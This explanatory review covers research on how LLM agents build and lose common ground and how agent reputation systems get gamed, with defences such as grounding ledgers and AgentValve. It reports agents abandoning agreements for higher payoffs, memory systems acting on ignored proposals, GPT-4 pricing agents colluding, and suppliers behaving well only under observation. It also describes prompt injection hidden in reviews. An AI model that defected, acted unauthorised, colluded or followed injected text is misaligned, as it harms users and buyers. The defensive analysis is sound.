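In half the games, Yao and colleagues wiped one agent's context after every round, so it had no memory of earlier rounds with its partner. The share of rounds with the best joint plan was 6.3 percentage points lower with the resets for GPT-5 mini and 7.7 points lower for Qwen 3.5 Flash, but slightly higher for Sonnet 4.5. One likely reason is that Sonnet usually kept talking until it ran out of messages, while the other two often stopped early. A Sonnet pair could therefore rebuild within a round the common ground that other pairs carried over from the last one.

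Memory can also lead a pair to repeat a poor plan. Agents almost never repeated their purchases after a round that exceeded the supply. After a round that stayed within the supply but fell short of the best plan, they repeated them 29.2% of the time. This rate was 40.7% when both agents remembered the earlier rounds and 15.9% when one agent's memory had been reset. The pattern was most extreme in Qwen pairs without conflicting goals, which repeated a poor plan after 31 of 51 such rounds with memory and five of 24 with resets. The resets improved these pairs' results. An agent that reads "this worked last time" in a shared log could also repeat a poor plan.

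Pairs also rarely took turns getting the better deal when their goals conflicted. The higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and pairs alternated through all four rounds in 2.2% of cases. Taking turns requires both agents to remember whose turn it is, and whoever goes second has to trust the other.

The short names that pairs of people settle on for unfamiliar shapes, such as "the dinosaur", mean little to a newcomer. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, looked for such names in 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and compared these pairs with recordings of 42 human pairs. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds, but their descriptions stayed long.

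Wang and colleagues then matched rounds from different pairs, so that the two speakers had described the same shape but never to each other. Among people, these artificial pairs shared less wording than real pairs did. Among agents, there was no detectable difference between artificial and real pairs. The agents seem to have understood each other because they described shapes in detail and in similar words, with little help from anything they had established together. That works for a shape both can see, but it may not work for a word like "checked", especially between agents built on different models.

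### Agreements that agents don't carry out

Besides lost history and stubborn repetition, Yao and colleagues identify two ways pairs fail. One is splitting a resource equally. Both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best plan. An equal split looks fair and lets the agents avoid finding out how much each needs.

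The other is agreeing on a plan and then buying something else. Using a language model as a judge, Yao and colleagues found abandoned agreements in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds in which purchases exceeded the supply. Sometimes an agent worked out its purchase from scratch, without referring to the plan it had proposed. In other cases an agent proposed a plan, its partner accepted, and the agent then switched to an option that offered it more points. These figures are approximate because the judge's labels agreed only moderately with human ones.

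Switching to an option with a higher reward looks like cheating, and Yao and colleagues say that they have not fully separated failures of grounding from rational defection. But switching was often a poor way to cheat, because if the agreed plan used up a resource and the partner kept to it, taking more left both agents with nothing. The partner sees the same broken promise whatever the cause, and a reputation system would probably record it the same way. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict whether the agent will keep its agreements.

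Yao and colleagues also tested whether the agents simply lacked information. In 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen, they put both agents' projects in both prompts before the conversation began. The judge supplied the last two rows of this table.

| Share of rounds, except efficiency | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Best joint plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |
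| Supply exceeded | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Equal split that missed the best plan | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor plan repeated, where the pair could have improved it | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Mistaken picture of the partner's situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Agreement abandoned | 14.8% | 13.8% |

This is the closest the experiment comes to giving agents common ground as a first-class input. The agents almost stopped misjudging each other's situation and wasted fewer points. But they broke their agreements about as often as before and were twice as likely to stay with a poor plan. Facts about a partner's needs don't remind an agent of what it promised, so a useful input would have to include the promises too. The test covered only one pairing. Yao and colleagues chose it as the weakest pair of different models under strong conflict, although by their own results Qwen did worse with Sonnet.

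### Checking the work and describing it clearly

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four puzzles that neither agent could solve alone. They ran 100 conversations of up to 30 turns for each puzzle.

| Puzzle | How the agents differ | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | One sees the target sequence, the other places the symbols | 34% |
| Map | One sees the map, the other moves | 55% |
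| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% |
| Scene | Each sees a picture with different objects missing | 80% |

Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list every error in the conversations, then sorted the 1,621 errors into six groups. Failures to verify were the largest group, at 34.7%. In one grid puzzle, the checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool. Another 17.4% were failures of grounding, such as describing an object as one of "some items near the towel" when the partner needed to know which one.

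Failures to verify were more common in successful conversations (89.3%) than in failed ones (70.3%), so agents often recover from them. Grounding failures appeared in 42.1% of successful conversations and 62.7% of failed ones. The clearest difference was in how often agents ignored feedback, for example by submitting an answer that the tool had already rejected. They did this in 21.5% of successful conversations and 78.5% of failed ones.

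Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions to both agents' prompts to treat their interpretations as guesses, trust tool results over intuition and confirm shared understanding before going on. Overall success rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. Success rates rose on all four puzzles, but no single puzzle's gain was large enough to rule out chance. No comparison group got general advice of similar length, so it is unclear whether these particular instructions caused the gain. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the GPT-5 pairs that Wang and colleagues tested had much less trouble with abstract shapes, though on a different task.

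Some of the GPT-4o agents gave in when a partner disagreed, even when they had been right. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) argue that standard training from human preferences doesn't teach a model to tell a helpful suggestion from a misleading one. Their method also shows the model a version of the conversation with a note that the partner's suggestion won't help. It penalises the model for answering very differently in the two versions, while still rewarding it for completing the task. A suggestion should then change the model's behaviour mainly when following it improves the result. On average, agents trained this way reached more common ground than agents with standard training.

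A third agent can also help a group notice a misunderstanding. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025), the agent gave no answers and only prompted the others to re-examine their assumptions. It improved the group's results most when its training had accounted for the others reinterpreting what it said.

### Agreement that hides a disagreement

Careful checking can't resolve a misunderstanding that neither side has noticed. *Illusion of Alignment* gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some code. The lead means an old library for the language Lua, but the engineer spends a week on its modern successor, PyTorch, and nothing in their conversation hints at the problem.

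The proposed remedy is a short multiple-choice test. A language model is given the conversation and each participant's public role, and it writes questions about what they agreed. The participants answer separately, and different answers indicate a possible disagreement. For the Polish order, one question might be who or what checks a page before delivery. The buyer would choose "a second translator" and the supplier "spelling software", and they could resolve the difference before the firm paid.

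Writing good questions is difficult. GPT-5.4, the best of nine existing models, reached an F1 of 49.5% on 300 invented dialogues with planted disagreements, compared with 32.2% when it only listed the disagreements it suspected. Its score rose to 82.0% when it could also see the participants' private goals and assumptions, so most of the difficulty came from information missing from the conversation. Only 24.2% of the planted disagreements were about what a term meant. A shared vocabulary would not settle the rest, which concerned things like standards, scope, assumptions and procedures.

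A small model trained to write such questions also found hidden disagreements across 18 real working meetings, and the participants confirmed an average of 2.89 per meeting.

The questions helped teams of agents too. On HiddenBench, where agents must pool what each knows, a team built on the small model Qwen3-8B solved 24.6% of tasks by discussion. Asking the agents to reconsider raised this to 26.2%, and the trained model's questions raised it to 35.4%. Questions from an untrained model prompted extra discussion just as often but raised the score only to 27.7%, so the content of the questions seems to matter more than the extra discussion. Teams built on GPT-5.4 gained 7.6 points.

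These agents all wanted their team to succeed, but a supplier that planned to skimp could work out which answer the buyer wanted and choose it. The test would then not reveal the supplier's intentions, though the buyer would at least have a clear promise on record.

### What survives in memory

An agreement also has to last until somebody acts on it. If an order takes weeks, an agent may no longer have the original conversation in its context. Memory software condenses the conversation into notes and retrieves some of them later. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreements between an agent and its user, rather than between two agents, survive this process.

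In one scenario, an assistant offers to turn down all future sales pitches. The user accepts in one version of the history and changes the subject in the other. Weeks later a pitch arrives. The assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. Chen and colleagues count a pair of histories as correct only if the assistant gets both right, so an assistant that always acts or always asks scores zero.

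The study tested light versions of four models: GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek Flash. Without memory, the models got between 0% and 10% of pairs right. With the whole conversation available, they got 3% to 14% right, and no combination of model and memory system exceeded 23%. They did somewhat better at applying an agreement only in the situations the user had specified, but the highest score was 43%.

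The memory systems failed at different stages. With LangMem, 46% of the errors arose because the notes left out whether the user had agreed. With A-Mem, 55% arose because the software stored that information but didn't retrieve it. When the agent was given the complete conversation, the evidence was available to it in 71% of the cases it got wrong.

Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, made a more worrying mistake. When they kept in memory a proposal of their own that the user had ignored, they stored it as confirmed information or a fact about the user between 86% and 100% of the time. Between a buyer and a supplier, the same mistake could lead an agent to treat an unanswered offer as an agreed contract term.

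Remembering more of a conversation can make an agent more likely to act on proposals the user ignored. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to one memory system, Mem0, the share of cases in which Qwen carried out ignored proposals rose from 26% to 53%. Adding a label for whether the user had accepted each proposal was much more useful. Compared with the proposal text alone, labels raised Qwen's score from 9% to 34% and DeepSeek's from 7% to 41%, though Gemini's stayed near zero. In a separate test, DeepSeek with reasoning scored 73% when given the labels and only 7% without them. Reasoning apparently helps an agent use the labels but doesn't replace them.

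Chen and colleagues built these labels into a "Grounding Layer" with three parts. A ledger records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the other side accepted, where it applies and which part of the conversation shows this. A gate checks the ledger before the agent does anything consequential. Another check searches the original conversation for proposals or revisions that may be missing from the ledger.

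| Model and memory | Pairs right, without the layer | Pairs right, with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, full conversation | 6% | 56% |
| Qwen, full conversation | 13% | 49% |
| DeepSeek, LangMem | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen, LangMem | 21% | 51% |

With LangMem, the layer also reduced unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. Some of the improvement comes from the checks alone. When Chen and colleagues removed the ledger but kept the same rules and access to the conversation, DeepSeek's score with a third memory system, MemOS, fell from 44% to 27%. The ledger made no significant difference for Qwen.

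In a collection of real chats, users ignored 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41.3% only implicitly. The tested agents reacted to both in much the same way. Software agents could avoid this ambiguity with a rule that silence never counts as acceptance.

### Conventions that spread through a population

Common ground can also form across a whole market without anyone writing it down. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs. Each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same one and losing 50 if not. It had a record of its last five encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. With each of the four models tested, all the agents ended up using the same letter, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

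Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may already know this game, a standard one in the field, from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that memorised patterns can't fully explain the result, because agents have to adapt to other agents' choices during the game. Even if the reply is right, picking the same letter is far simpler than agreeing on what counts as a checked page.

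Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the letters Q and M drifted towards M as a group, although individual agents had no detectable preference at first, picking M 50.8% of the time. The bias came from how they reacted to their early encounters. Agents that had failed with M against Q and then with Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, unbiased agents would have chosen Q in 85% of cases, but these agents did so in only 45%. M was ahead by the third encounter, and further encounters reinforced the lead. A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore miss a meaning that the whole market will drift towards.

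A few stubborn agents can also overturn an established convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. Experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%. With language models, the threshold varied with the model and the letter the group was using, from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. If suppliers learned the meaning of "checked" only from each other, a few that always used it for a spelling check might change it for everyone. A published definition would give buyers a standard to hold suppliers to.

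### What a record of common ground should hold

These failures suggest what an agent needs to have in front of it when it acts:

| Entry | For the Polish order | The failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The buyer proposed that a second translator read every page | An agent forgets or misattributes a proposal |
| Acceptance | The supplier accepted and restated the term | Memory turns an unanswered proposal into an agreement |
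| Scope | These 400 pages only | An agent applies a term to a job it was never meant for |
| Date | Agreed on Monday, in force until delivery | An old plan continues out of habit |
| Revision | Both moved the deadline to Saturday, replacing Friday | The agents act on different versions |

Chen and colleagues tested the ledger's entries for proposals, acceptance and scope between an agent and its user. Their benchmark includes agreements that the user later revises, but its two main scores measure only acceptance and scope. The ledger they describe has no separate entry for dates. Researchers have tested other parts of the idea between agents, namely visible facts about each side's needs, multiple-choice questions and shared principles. None of these studies gave two agents with different owners a common ledger of their agreements.

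Agents using such a ledger would need a rule for who may write in it, which a personal assistant doesn't need. If each agent keeps its own ledger, both can honestly record different terms. A platform could instead keep one copy and add an entry only after both agents confirm it, so that neither could record its own proposal as an agreement. Before adding a term, the platform could also have the agents answer a few multiple-choice questions about it and store their answers with it. A buyer who leaves a bad rating could then cite the relevant entry, and later buyers could see whether the supplier had broken a promise or understood the order differently.

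The agents would still have to consult the ledger at the right moment. When Chen and colleagues removed the check before consequential actions, their agents chose the right action less often. The buyer's software could therefore compare a payment with the ledger before releasing it. It should also check periodically whether the agreed plan is still good, since the agents that Yao and colleagues tested repeated a poor plan even with full information.

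## Ways to game a reputation system, and defences

In a reputation system, a supplier trades under some identity, buyers report on its work, and the next buyer's agent reads the reports. A cheat can corrupt any of these steps. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) analyses three threats: whitewashing, careless or dishonest feedback, and Sybil attacks, in which one party controls many false identities. Language-model agents face other threats too, because they read text that strangers wrote and rely on notes about what they agreed.

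| Step | Attack | What reaches the buyer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One party runs many names, drops a bad one or buys a good one | A record that somebody else earned, or an empty one |
| Reports | Self-praise through proxies, rating rings, slander, threats of retaliation | Scores that don't reflect the work |
| Conduct | Honest small jobs before a large fraud, or good behaviour only under observation | An accurate record that predicts the wrong thing |
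| Reading | Review text written to steer the model that reads it | Instructions that look like evidence |
| Agreement | False claims about what the parties agreed | Terms that it never accepted |

### What a fresh name is worth

Suppose a supplier skimps on the Polish order, drops its name and registers another. With the purchase payoffs, skimping gains it 1 point. The new name costs k points, and as a newcomer the supplier earns L points less in its next round than it would have earned under its old name in good standing. It bears these costs only if there is a next round, which has probability δ. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

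δ × (k + L) ≥ 1.

With δ = 0.8, k + L must be at least 1.25. If names are free and buyers treat newcomers like everyone else, k and L are both zero. The supplier can then cheat on every order, take a new name each time to keep a clean record, and earn 3 points a round instead of 2.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how well a market can cope with cheats who return under new names. Each payoff in their model is 1 point lower than in the purchase example. After every round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the agents. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

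One defence is to make newcomers accept a low payoff at first. When a newcomer meets an established agent, the newcomer cooperates and the established agent defects, without harming its own reputation. The newcomer gets 0 and the established agent gets 3, instead of the 2 each would get if both cooperated. A newcomer that accepts this counts as established from the next round.

If one agent in five leaves each round, δ is 0.8 and newcomers make up a fifth of the market. Suppose established agents always collect dues. A newcomer then loses 2 points in the 80% of its matches that are with established agents, or 1.6 on average. Had it kept its old name, it would also have gained 1 point in the 20% of matches that are with newcomers, or 0.2 on average. L is therefore 1.8, more than the 1.25 needed. Established agents can collect dues in only 69% of these meetings, with a public random number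 deciding which, and still deter cheating. A fee for new names lowers the figure further:

| Cost of a new name, in points | Share of meetings in which newcomers must pay dues |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 1.25 | 0% |

Dues waste some of the benefit of trade, because the pair gets 3 points in total instead of 4. With free names, average earnings in this example fall from 2 points a round to about 1.89. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large market where agents occasionally make mistakes. Agents will keep their names only if established agents are sufficiently better off than newcomers, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer points from newcomers to established agents. Restricting newcomers to small orders also creates a gap, but nobody receives what the newcomers lose.

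If everyone agreed to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating, the market could treat newcomers well, but one mistake would end all trade. Collecting dues only after rounds in which somebody cheated wouldn't help much either, because in a large market somebody defects by mistake in almost every round.

Friedman and Resnick found versions of these dues in real markets. Sellers on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and people trading cards for the game Magic expected newcomers to send theirs first. A new translation agent might have to accept a lower price or wait until after delivery to be paid.

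Entry fees can replace dues entirely, but they exclude some honest participants. Friedman and Resnick describe a market where agents stay for ten rounds on average and money matters a hundred times less to wealthy participants than to poor ones. Under the condition above, the fee must be at least 111 points to deter wealthy participants from cheating. A poor participant can expect to gain only 10 points from a lifetime of honest trade, so it would not join.

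They also propose an identity service that certifies one name per person in each market and refuses to certify a second. The service uses a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it certify a name without seeing it, like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The holder stays anonymous but can't start again under a new name. This suits people better than software, because one operator may have good reasons to run hundreds of agents. The certificate would have to belong to the operator, whose agents would share one reputation record.

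A cheat can avoid starting again without a reputation by buying a good name. Friedman and Resnick mention two models of this trade by Tadelis. In one, more skilled sellers pass their names to less skilled ones, which makes reputations less informative. In the other, an agent that can privately sell its name has a reason to behave well until it leaves, because a damaged name would sell for less. Clearing the record whenever a name is sold would protect customers from inherited reputations but remove that reason to behave well.

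### False reports and missing ones

A supplier can praise itself through proxies, join a ring whose members praise each other, or slander its rivals. Cairn and ALIGN withstood some attacks of this kind in simulations, as long as most raters were honest.

Honest raters may also keep quiet. A buyer that reports a bad job mainly helps strangers, and the supplier may retaliate with a bad report of its own. According to Friedman and Resnick, eBay's founder had to urge users, who apparently feared retaliation, to leave negative feedback when it was deserved. Sellers can also reward silence. After a mix-up, one seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked them not to leave a negative comment.

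If bad reports are rare for these reasons, nearly everyone has a high score. Hu and colleagues point out that almost all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that much of the rise in ratings reflects laxer standards rather than better service. A platform can reduce retaliation by hiding both reports until both sides have submitted them, but the buyer must then wait to warn others.

Removing bad reports weakens the incentive to cooperate. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) models markets in which agents can edit their own records, for example by persuading customers to withdraw bad reviews. An agent that can erase any report can always keep its current record, so its prospects never get worse. It will cooperate only if a good report improves those prospects enough to outweigh what it gives up by cooperating, and there is a limit to how much they can improve.

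For example, suppose an agent values a point in the next round at 0.8 of a point now. With the purchase payoffs, its future is always worth between 5 and 15 points. Each act of cooperation must add at least 1.25 points to that value, so the agent cooperates at most eight times on average, even over thousands of rounds.

Pei proves that agents with long enough lives almost never cooperate if they can erase reports. They also almost never cooperate if they can add false reports and genuine reports are sometimes wrong. If genuine reports were always accurate, a single bad one would prove that the agent had cheated, however much false praise it added. Some cooperation can survive among agents with lives of intermediate length, depending on the payoffs. A registry would therefore do better to let suppliers respond to a bad report than to let them remove it.

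### Why a neutral formula can't stop false identities

Many reputation systems work from a graph of which agents trust which others, and by how much. A reputation function turns this graph into scores. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the agents' names. Symmetry means no agent gets special treatment, but Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that it also leaves a system open to Sybil attacks.

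Suppose five agents trade with one another, with Ada at the top of the ranking and Ed at the bottom. Ed creates five false identities and copies every link among the original five. The false Ada has the same pattern of links as the real one, so a symmetric function must give them the same score. Ed therefore controls an identity that shares first place, although no honest agent has ever trusted it.

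Loiseau (2016) explains in *Network Economics* that no symmetric reputation function can guarantee that agents won't improve their rank through false identities, even if each agent can add only one. This applies to PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links.

A reputation system can resist fake identities by measuring trust from a chosen starting agent, so that this agent is no longer interchangeable with the others. One such method, called maximum flow, gives each link a limited capacity and scores an agent by how much trust can flow to it from the buyer. An agent's copies can trust each other as much as they like, but trust reaches the group only through links from agents outside it, so the agent can't raise its own score by adding identities.

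An agent may still improve its rank by lowering a rival's score. Suppose the buyer trusts Ada up to 5 points and Ben up to 3, and Ada trusts Ben up to 5. Ben scores 8, because the buyer's trust reaches him both directly and through Ada, while Ada scores 5. If Ada withdraws her trust in Ben, he falls to 3 and she ranks first. PathRank, which uses only the best single path to each agent, also prevents this, because Ada can only lower the scores of agents whose best path runs through her, and they already rank below her.

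The drawback is that there is no longer one public score, so two buyers can get different rankings of the same suppliers. An honest supplier with no path from the buyer gets no trust. If everyone uses the same starting agents, as in EigenTrust, everyone gets the same ranking again, but those agents must be honest, and a cheat has good reason to bribe or impersonate them.

### Good conduct as preparation

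An accurate record can also mislead. At δ = 0.8, a supplier that loses its good reputation forgoes an average of 4 points on later orders. If an order is more than four times the usual size, skimping on it gains more than 4 points, so the supplier does better by cheating even if every later buyer will know. A supplier can therefore build a good record on small jobs in order to cheat on a large one.

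Weighting each report by the value of its order makes such records more expensive to build. A buyer can also split a large order into parts and pay for each part after checking it, though this takes longer and requires more checks.

Other suppliers behave well only when somebody is watching. They might do careful work for buyers that usually leave ratings and skimp for those that never do, or recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. A platform could hide how often each buyer leaves ratings and place test orders that look like ordinary ones. It would have to pay for those orders, and a capable model might still find a clue that an order is a test.

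### Text that steers the reader

A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as text, and it can confuse the two. A review may contain a passage aimed at the model instead of a human customer, such as a false notice that the platform has already approved the supplier. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Unlike an ordinary false review, a single injected passage may be enough to mislead the model, however many honest reviews surround it.

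The purchasing agent is safer if it sees only scores, counts and fixed categories of complaint, but it then loses the explanations that might show whether a bad score was fair. Alternatively, a separate model with no power to spend money could read the reviews and fill in a form for the purchasing agent. An attack in a review could still corrupt the form, but couldn't trigger a payment directly.

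Common ground has a similar weakness. A supplier can write "as we agreed last week, software will do the checking" when the buyer never agreed to that. If the buyer's agent has lost the original conversation, it may accept the claim as a reminder. Even when no one was cheating, the two personal agents that Chen and colleagues tested usually stored their own ignored proposals as confirmed facts. A dishonest partner could exploit this error by mentioning a term repeatedly until it appeared in the agent's notes.

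False claims of agreement can also produce false reports. A buyer that wants a refund might invent a promise and accuse the supplier of breaking it. If a ledger accepted entries only after both sides confirmed them, it would settle many such disputes. But confirmation would slow each agreement, and the ledger would not cover terms that the parties left unwritten because they seemed obvious.

### What each defence costs

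Marketplaces can accept ratings only from buyers with proof of payment. This stops proxies that never buy anything, but a supplier can still buy from itself through a proxy. If it pays $100 and the marketplace keeps 2%, the supplier gets $98 back and the false review costs $2. Publishing the proof may also reveal who trades with whom. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues describe a system in which certified agents sign their records, so an investigator can trace a suspicious record to its author. They acknowledge that signatures can't guarantee the records are true.

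Deposits make cheating expensive even for an agent that plans to leave. They also tie up money that small honest operators may not have, and somebody must decide who loses a deposit. Plain entry fees need no such judge, which Friedman and Resnick see as an advantage. Deposits don't fully solve the Sybil problem either. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider study blockchain systems in which the same deposits back several services. They prove that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both an attack in which a cheat uses some of its identities and keeps the others out, and one in which several of its identities attack together. A translation market has a different structure, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly, but the same tension could arise there.

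Robust averages, such as the median, limit the effect of extreme reports. If a supplier has nine ratings of 0.9 and a slanderer adds a 0, the mean falls to 0.81 while the median stays at 0.9. However, the median hides occasional cheating. A supplier that does 80 jobs perfectly and cheats on 20 still has a median rating of 1.

Weighting raters by their own reputations reduces the influence of new proxies, but it also gives little weight to an honest newcomer's warning and makes highly trusted raters more attractive targets for bribery.

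A platform could instead pay for honest reports. Loiseau describes peer prediction, which rewards a buyer according to how well its report predicts another buyer's. Suppose half of all suppliers are good and satisfy 85% of buyers, and the rest are poor and satisfy 45%. A satisfied buyer should expect a 71% chance that the same supplier will satisfy another buyer, while a dissatisfied buyer should expect a 54% chance. The platform turns each report into the matching forecast and pays more for better forecasts. A dissatisfied buyer that reports honestly is paid based on the 54% forecast, which it believes, so it can expect to earn more than by lying.

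Paying buyers for feedback works if they expect each other to be honest, but they can also all agree to report satisfaction whatever happens. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, look for payments that resist such collusion. The platform also has to fund the payments and estimate the probabilities used to set them.

Another approach is to limit the damage from cheats who succeed. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that does this for each malicious or incompetent user while letting honest users deal with each other. The worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions and doesn't depend on the number of users.

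### AgentValve: a limit on the money at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies a limit of this kind to payments between AI agents. The protocol, from October 2026, is partly a response to cheap rating manipulation on ERC-8004. It uses links from each agent to the agents it trusts, rather than a score computed from ratings. Each link has a capacity in money, and a buyer can pay a supplier only if the links between them can carry the whole amount.

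Suppose the kitchenware firm's agent wants to pay a new supplier $300. It trusts agent D up to $500 and agent E up to $150. D trusts the supplier up to $200, and E trusts it up to $150. The two routes can carry $350 in total, so the payment can go ahead. A program on a blockchain transfers the $300 and reserves $200 of capacity on the route through D and $100 on the route through E. Until the firm gives feedback, no other payment can use the reserved capacity.

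- After good feedback, the capacity becomes available again, and the firm gains a direct link to the supplier worth $300.
- After neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again but no new link appears.
- After bad feedback, the reserved capacity disappears from every link on both routes.

If the supplier cheats and the firm reports it, the links from D and E to the supplier have only $50 of capacity left. The firm doesn't get its money back, but the supplier can't use those links to take more than $350 in total, however many names it controls. More generally, honest agents can't have more at risk at any moment than the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. Links among dishonest agents don't raise this limit.

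A new supplier can get its first link from a "TrustRoot", an agent that the designers assume to be honest. The supplier pays a nonrefundable fee and receives an equal amount of capacity, so a cheat that wants to steal $100 this way must first pay $100. The fee serves the same purpose as Friedman and Resnick's dues. A supplier can also earn capacity, but each well-reviewed job adds only as much as the job cost, so it can't use a few small jobs to prepare a large fraud.

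False complaints also cost the attacker money. A dishonest buyer could route payments through honest agents and then complain to destroy their links. But to get a route into the honest part of the network, it must first pay honest suppliers and give them good feedback. AgentValve also limits each route to H links, so each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between them.

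Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a trust network built from about six months of Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. They added up to 10,000 false identities to groups marked as dishonest. Under two simple rules that counted positive feedback or the value of praised transactions, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. Under AgentValve, it did not change. This follows from the design, because they kept the honest agents' links to the dishonest groups fixed. The test shows that the limit holds once those links exist, but it does not measure how easily a skilled cheat could persuade honest agents to create more.

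When routes could have 16 links, the attack with false complaints destroyed 15 dollars of capacity per dollar paid on an artificial network, which is the theoretical maximum. On the Ethereum network, the average was at most 3.6 dollars, because low-capacity links elsewhere on the route limited the damage.

The protection also blocks many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues tested payments of up to about $12 between 100 pairs of agents on the Ethereum network. With up to ten links per path and eight paths per payment, AgentValve could carry only half of them. For 44%, the network didn't have enough capacity under any limits. On an artificial network with 8,192 agents and many more links per agent, the same settings could carry every payment tested. That is encouraging for a mature market, but a new market needs protection while its network is still sparse.

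Sending a payment over a direct link cost between $0.04 and $0.21 and used about three times as much of the blockchain's computing capacity as an ordinary transfer. Longer routes cost more. Direct links may be common, since 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data were between pairs that had traded before.

The guarantee also depends on buyers recognising fraud in time. If the kitchenware firm can't tell that the Polish is poor before the deadline, the capacity is freed and the supplier can cheat the next buyer. The limit caps the money at risk at any one moment but not the total losses over a year. A dishonest buyer can also block honest payments by reserving capacity, giving no feedback until the deadline and then reserving it again. Zhang and colleagues leave a remedy for this to future work.

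### Cooperation against outsiders

These defences all aim to help agents cooperate, but suppliers can also cooperate against their customers. Suppose two translation agents can each charge a high price or undercut the other. If both charge the high price, each earns 2 points. If only one undercuts, it wins more orders and earns 3 while the other earns 0. If both undercut, each earns 1. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the purchase example, except that the payoffs leave out the customer. If the suppliers expect at least a 50% chance of competing again, the threat of a price war can keep both prices high.

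More suppliers make this harder. Suppose n suppliers share the profit equally at the high price, and one that undercuts takes it all for one round before a price war ends everyone's profits. Keeping to the high price is then worthwhile if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, up to five suppliers can keep prices high. They don't need a written agreement, but they must be able to notice when one of them undercuts the others. If rivals notice only some of the time, undercutting becomes more attractive. Public transaction records make undercutting easy to notice, and software can check them after every sale.

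In the traveller's dilemma in *CoopEval*, two sellers do best as a pair when both name the highest price. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested came closer to that outcome when they kept the same partner, and closest when they could sign contracts. The game has no customers, but if the sellers had real ones, a regulator might call the same behaviour price fixing.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied pricing in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their agents, built on GPT-4, set prices in a simulated market and soon reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in prompt wording substantially affected how high prices went. Concern about starting a price war appeared to be part of the reason. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a simulated market lacks many of the pressures of a real one, but the result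 shows that agents can behave like a cartel without their suppliers planning it.

Competing suppliers built on the same model might cooperate to keep prices high from the first order, even without a shared history. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated with a player described as just like them.

Some defences against cheating could strengthen a group of suppliers that collude to keep prices high. Dues, deposits and entry fees keep out newcomers that might charge less. Established suppliers could also give a cheaper rival bad ratings or refuse to vouch for it, and buyers would see only that the rival had a poor reputation. A platform could reduce this risk by publishing whether suppliers kept their promises while showing each price only to the parties involved. Suppliers would then find it harder to detect undercutting, but buyers would also find it harder to tell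 whether they were paying too much.

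## A public agent registry in use: ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a reputation system for AI agents that has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026. All its entries are public, so researchers have been able to check how many registered agents offer a service and how much of the feedback looks genuine.

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep copies of and extend by common rules, so no single company can change old entries or stop people adding new ones. These computers can also run small programs that accept entries and answer queries. ERC-8004 describes three of these programs, called registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description, and the reputation registry stores feedback. The validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks, such as repeating an agent's work or using special hardware to confirm which code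 it ran.

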